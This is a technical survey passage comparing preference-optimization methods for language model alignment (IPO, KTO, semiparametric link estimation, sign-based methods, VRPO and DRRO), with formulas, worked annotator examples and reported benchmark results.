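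The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when annotators as a group disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer A, three chosen at random will all pick the same answer 52% of the time. Developers often collect only one label per pair, which makes the record unanimous automatically.

DPO is the most prone to overfitting, because its loss keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the recorded winner. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection, because developers regularize it and it underfits pairs on which all annotators agree, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

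### IPO: a bounded reward

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the objective in terms of preference probabilities:

maximize over π:  E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed sampling distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)] gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. The trouble arises because this function is unbounded. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so an answer's reward is its win rate against μ, a number between 0 and 1. The self-play method of Calandriello and colleagues draws the comparison answers from the policy itself instead of μ.

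With two answers, the win rates differ by p − 0.5, and an even reference policy gives

π*(A) = σ((p − 0.5)/τ)

When annotators are almost evenly split, the log-odds are about four times p − 0.5, so IPO with a KL coefficient of 0.25 behaves much like DPO with a coefficient of 1. The table shows how often each optimal policy gives A.

| Annotators who prefer A | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.25 | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 2.5 |
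|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 69% | 52% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% | 55% | 54% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% | 61% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 55% |

IPO can train on recorded comparisons directly. Write h for how far the policy has moved the log-odds of the winner w over the loser l:

h = log[π(w)/π(l)] − log[π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)]

The loss is the average of (h − 1/(2τ))², so each comparison pulls h towards a fixed target. When annotators disagree, the pulls partly cancel. In the 70/30 example, 70% of comparisons pull the log-odds of A towards 1/(2τ) and 30% pull them towards −1/(2τ), so they settle at the weighted average, 0.2/τ, which matches the formula above.

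In a small test with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair, DPO moved to a single answer at every value of τ, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as τ rose. When an answer had never won a comparison, DPO also drove its probability to zero. In another small test, with four answers, the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time and the first beat the second 99% of the time. IPO chose the fourth answer, but DPO chose the first. DPO's choice is puzzling because an exact Bradley–Terry fit to equally frequent pairs ranks answers by overall win rate and would also put the fourth first. The cause is probably something in the training run rather than the objective.

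An answer's win rate under IPO depends on which answers it is compared with, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula that explicitly includes the sampling distribution. In the four-answer test, if the second answer made up more than about 58% of the samples and the others were equally common, the first answer would have the highest win rate, even though the fourth still beats every other answer. IPO ranks answers by their Borda scores, as a pooled reward model does, so it has the same problems with averaging over different people.

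*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that the fixed target can also be too weak to make the winner the more probable answer, even when the policy fits it perfectly. At τ = 0.1, the target multiplies the winner's odds over the loser by about 148, which is too little if the reference policy made the loser 1,000 times as probable as the winner. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both answers can therefore become less probable while text that nobody has judged becomes more probable.

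IPO changes what the optimizer maximizes, without offering a better account of how people choose.

### KTO: gains, losses and a reference point

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes how people evaluate gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and further changes matter less as the outcome moves away from that point. They also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, by a median factor of 2.25 in Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 experiments.

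Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used this theory to train language models on single answers marked desirable or undesirable, with no comparisons. For an answer y, let r(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The reference point z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which the algorithm estimates roughly from each batch. Training maximizes the average value of

- λ_D · σ(k[r(y) − z₀]) for a desirable answer
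- λ_U · σ(k[z₀ − r(y)]) for an undesirable one

The steepness k (β in the paper) controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two weights control loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's curve raised the gain or loss to a power, but this made training unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function. The logistic function therefore remains, but it no longer describes how people choose between two answers.

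KTO did well in tests. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with each pair split into a desirable and an undesirable answer. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
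| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, value never levels off | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The last row is the closest to human loss aversion, and it scores lower than equal weights on both tests, much lower on BIG-Bench Hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable answers as much total weight as undesirable ones, or up to 1.5 times as much. They acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. So the results support a value that levels off around a reference point, but not the idea that KTO works because it copies people's loss aversion.

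Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. A reinforcement learning method that gave every winner a reward of +1 and every loser −1 performed as well as DPO on all but the largest of seven models. A crude reward was often enough to match DPO if the loss had a suitable shape.

Because KTO's value function levels off, an answer far from the reference point has little effect on training. This helps with mislabelled data, but it also means KTO can ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. KTO also treats small majorities much like large ones. In the 70/30 example with equal weights, the average value of A is 0.4 · σ(k[r(A) − z₀]) + 0.3, and for B the factor is −0.4 instead of 0.4. KTO holds z₀ constant within each update, so every update favours A over B, even after the model's preference for A reaches 70%. With a 51/49 split, the factors would be 0.02 and −0.02, which slows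 the updates but leaves their direction the same.

Ethayarajh and colleagues count it as an advantage that KTO favours the majority's answer when feedback is contradictory, because DPO's optimal policy can still favour the minority's answer if the reference policy does. But their theorem compares DPO's final policy with a single KTO update, and DPO's first update also favours the majority. They acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

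### When the link between value and choice is unknown

The logistic function is one example of a link, a curve that converts a reward gap into a choice probability. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the assumption that choices depend only on the reward gap but allows any increasing curve Ψ:

P(w preferred to l) = Ψ(h)

where h is the shift in log-odds defined for IPO. DPO is the special case Ψ(h) = σ(τh). The substitution works because the penalized optimum makes the reward gap proportional to h, and the unknown curve absorbs the constant of proportionality.

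A developer can infer the curve's shape from choices among three or more answers. The earlier annotators violate the product rule by preferring A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 95% of the time. The first two reward gaps are equal and the third is their sum, so any increasing curve that gives 70% at a gap of one unit and 95% at two units fits these choices exactly. With enough such triples, the choices determine the rewards up to their scale and zero point. The developer then fixes the scale by choosing how far the policy may move from the reference policy in total, instead of choosing τ.

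Kallus proposes three ways to train the policy. The first finds the best increasing curve for each candidate policy and keeps the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. The second estimates the curve by smoothing the choices against h and then inserts it into the likelihood, which makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the curve. The third looks for the policy whose values of h best rank the comparisons by their outcome. Kallus proves that the first method converges to the right policy, but gives convergence rates only for the other two. Tests on synthetic data and with a Qwen3 language model served as proofs of concept.

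This does correct the description of people, but only within limits, because every pair must share one curve. No increasing curve fits the earlier example, where A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Since A beats B and C equally often, such a curve would imply that B and C are equally good, yet annotators strongly prefer B to C.

Other methods use only the direction of each preference. *The Sign Estimator* fits utilities whose order agrees with as many recorded choices as possible. This recovers the order of average utility if the answer with the higher average always wins a majority. That assumption fails in the 60/40 example, where a majority with mild preferences outvotes a minority that cares more.

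*Sign-SZPO* (2025) applies the same idea to improving a policy step by step. It uses comparisons to decide whether a change makes the policy better or worse, then takes a step whose size does not depend on the estimated margin. When the simulated annotators had a linear link, most of the competing methods that assumed a logistic one performed much worse, while *Sign-SZPO* performed about as well as before. A competing method that got the direction right but the margin wrong still learned useful behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that, for a pure maximizer, errors of scale do little harm if they preserve the order.

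### An auxiliary model that reduces variance

Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) keeps the simple reward model but trains a more flexible one alongside it. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, first train an auxiliary model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It need not give each answer a single score, so it can represent circular preferences. They then fit the reward model, or a DPO policy, with three terms:

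loss on the real labels − loss on the same pairs with predicted labels + loss on fresh pairs with predicted labels

The fresh pairs come from the reference policy. If the original pairs did too, the last two terms have the same average and cancel, so with unlimited data the fit is the same as before. With limited data, the two terms reduce the noise from the particular pairs annotators happened to see.

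This noise matters only when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In the 55/55/90 example, no set of rewards fits all three pairs, so the fitted rewards shift if a sample contains more comparisons of B with C. If the model were correct, the same rewards would fit every pair and the mix of comparisons would make no difference on average. Ye and colleagues prove that VRPO has lower variance when the model is misspecified but no asymptotic advantage when it is correct. VRPO estimates the misspecified model's best fit more precisely, but it does not correct the misspecification.

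VRPO's empirical gains were larger than this theory suggests. On HH-RLHF, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78–81% of the time. VRPO's win rate against Dr. DPO, a variant built to tolerate noisy labels, ranged from 64% with greedy decoding to 53% at a sampling temperature of 1. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, VRPO beat a model trained only by imitation in 94% of comparisons, compared with 91% for Dr. DPO, 84% for DPO and 79% for IPO. VRPO also learned from freshly generated answers with predicted labels, which may have helped in ways the variance theorem does not cover.

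The gains were smaller on a summarization dataset where the available reference policy differed from the one that had produced the pairs. In that case, the two correction terms may not cancel, and they can move the fit away from its original target.

### Minimizing worst-case regret

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) keeps the fitted reward model but changes how the optimizer uses it. For each prompt, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO) allows for every set of rewards whose total distance from the fitted rewards is at most a budget δ. The policy's regret under one such set is how much less expected reward it earns than the best policy for those rewards. DRRO minimizes the largest regret over all the sets.

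For two answers with a fitted gap d, the solution is to give the better one every time if δ is at most d. For a larger budget, its probability is

π(A) = ½ + d / (2δ)

In the 70/30 example, d is 0.85. A budget δ below 0.85 cannot reverse the ranking, so the policy always gives A. The policy gives A 92% of the time at δ = 1 and about 71% at δ = 2, and it approaches an even split as δ grows. A more common approach to robustness maximizes the worst-case reward instead of minimizing the worst-case regret. It is far more cautious here, switching to an even split as soon as δ exceeds 0.85. Wang and colleagues prove that if the fitted rewards rank the answers correctly, minimizing worst-case regret always gets at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case reward.

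A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical algorithm works with small groups of sampled answers. It adds a bonus for high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, and increases the budget as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters against one reward model and measured progress with a larger, separate one. They report the highest improvement each method reached before further training made the answers worse.

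| Method | Peak improvement on the separate reward model |
|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 |
| GRPO (scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt) | 1.27 |
| PPO (a standard reinforcement learning method) | 1.20 |
| DRRO, bonus to one sampled answer only | 1.17 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

DRRO limits the damage from a wrong reward, but its advantage depends on details of the algorithm, since the simpler version did worse than both standard methods. The training objective had no KL penalty, so the experiment does not show whether DRRO improves on the usual penalized training. Another reward model judged the results, and it could share errors with the one used for training.

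### Comparison and costs

| Method | Assumption dropped | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Reward is the log-odds of preference | Win rate against sampled answers | Changes the optimizer's goal |
| KTO | People compare pairs by the logistic rule | Value relative to a reference point | Mainly changes the optimizer, despite its psychological origin |
| Unknown link | The choice curve is logistic | Any increasing curve shared by all pairs | Corrects the description of people |
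| Sign methods | The size of a majority measures value | Only the direction of preference | Assumes less about people |
| VRPO | One simple model describes the labels well | An auxiliary preference model | Limits damage from sampling noise |
| DRRO | The fitted reward is accurate | All rewards within a budget | Changes the optimizer to limit damage |

None of these methods detects an error that most annotators share. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators preferred a confident wrong answer, and ordinary training at τ = 0.05 produced it 98% of the time. IPO at the equivalent strength, τ = 0.0125, also produces it 98% of the time. KTO and the sign methods also follow the majority, and VRPO's auxiliary model learns from the same labels. DRRO with a large budget gives the wrong answer less often, but never less than half the time.

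Some of the methods need more data. A sign method must identify the majority's choice, which takes many votes when annotators are almost evenly divided. Learning an unknown link requires comparisons that connect at least three answers with a wide range of gaps. VRPO needs a second model and many fresh answers, but no extra human labels. KTO instead uses simple approval or disapproval, which is cheaper to collect than comparisons. With Llama-7B, it still outperformed DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers.

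Relaxing the logistic assumption also has drawbacks when the logistic model is correct. Under that model, an answer that loses to another 99.99% of the time has a reward 9.2 lower, and one that loses 99% of the time has a reward 4.6 lower, but IPO gives the two almost the same penalty. Sign methods ignore this difference, and a method with an unknown link must use data to estimate a curve that DPO would have assumed correctly.

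The new parameters can be hard to set. KTO's best weights depend on the task and on the ratio of desirable to undesirable answers. DRRO needs a starting budget, a growth rate for that budget and a temperature for sharing out the bonus. Wang and colleagues set the starting budget by comparing the reward model with a stronger one on a pilot sample, and also used the stronger model to tune the other settings. A developer already training with its best reward model would need new human judgments to set these parameters.
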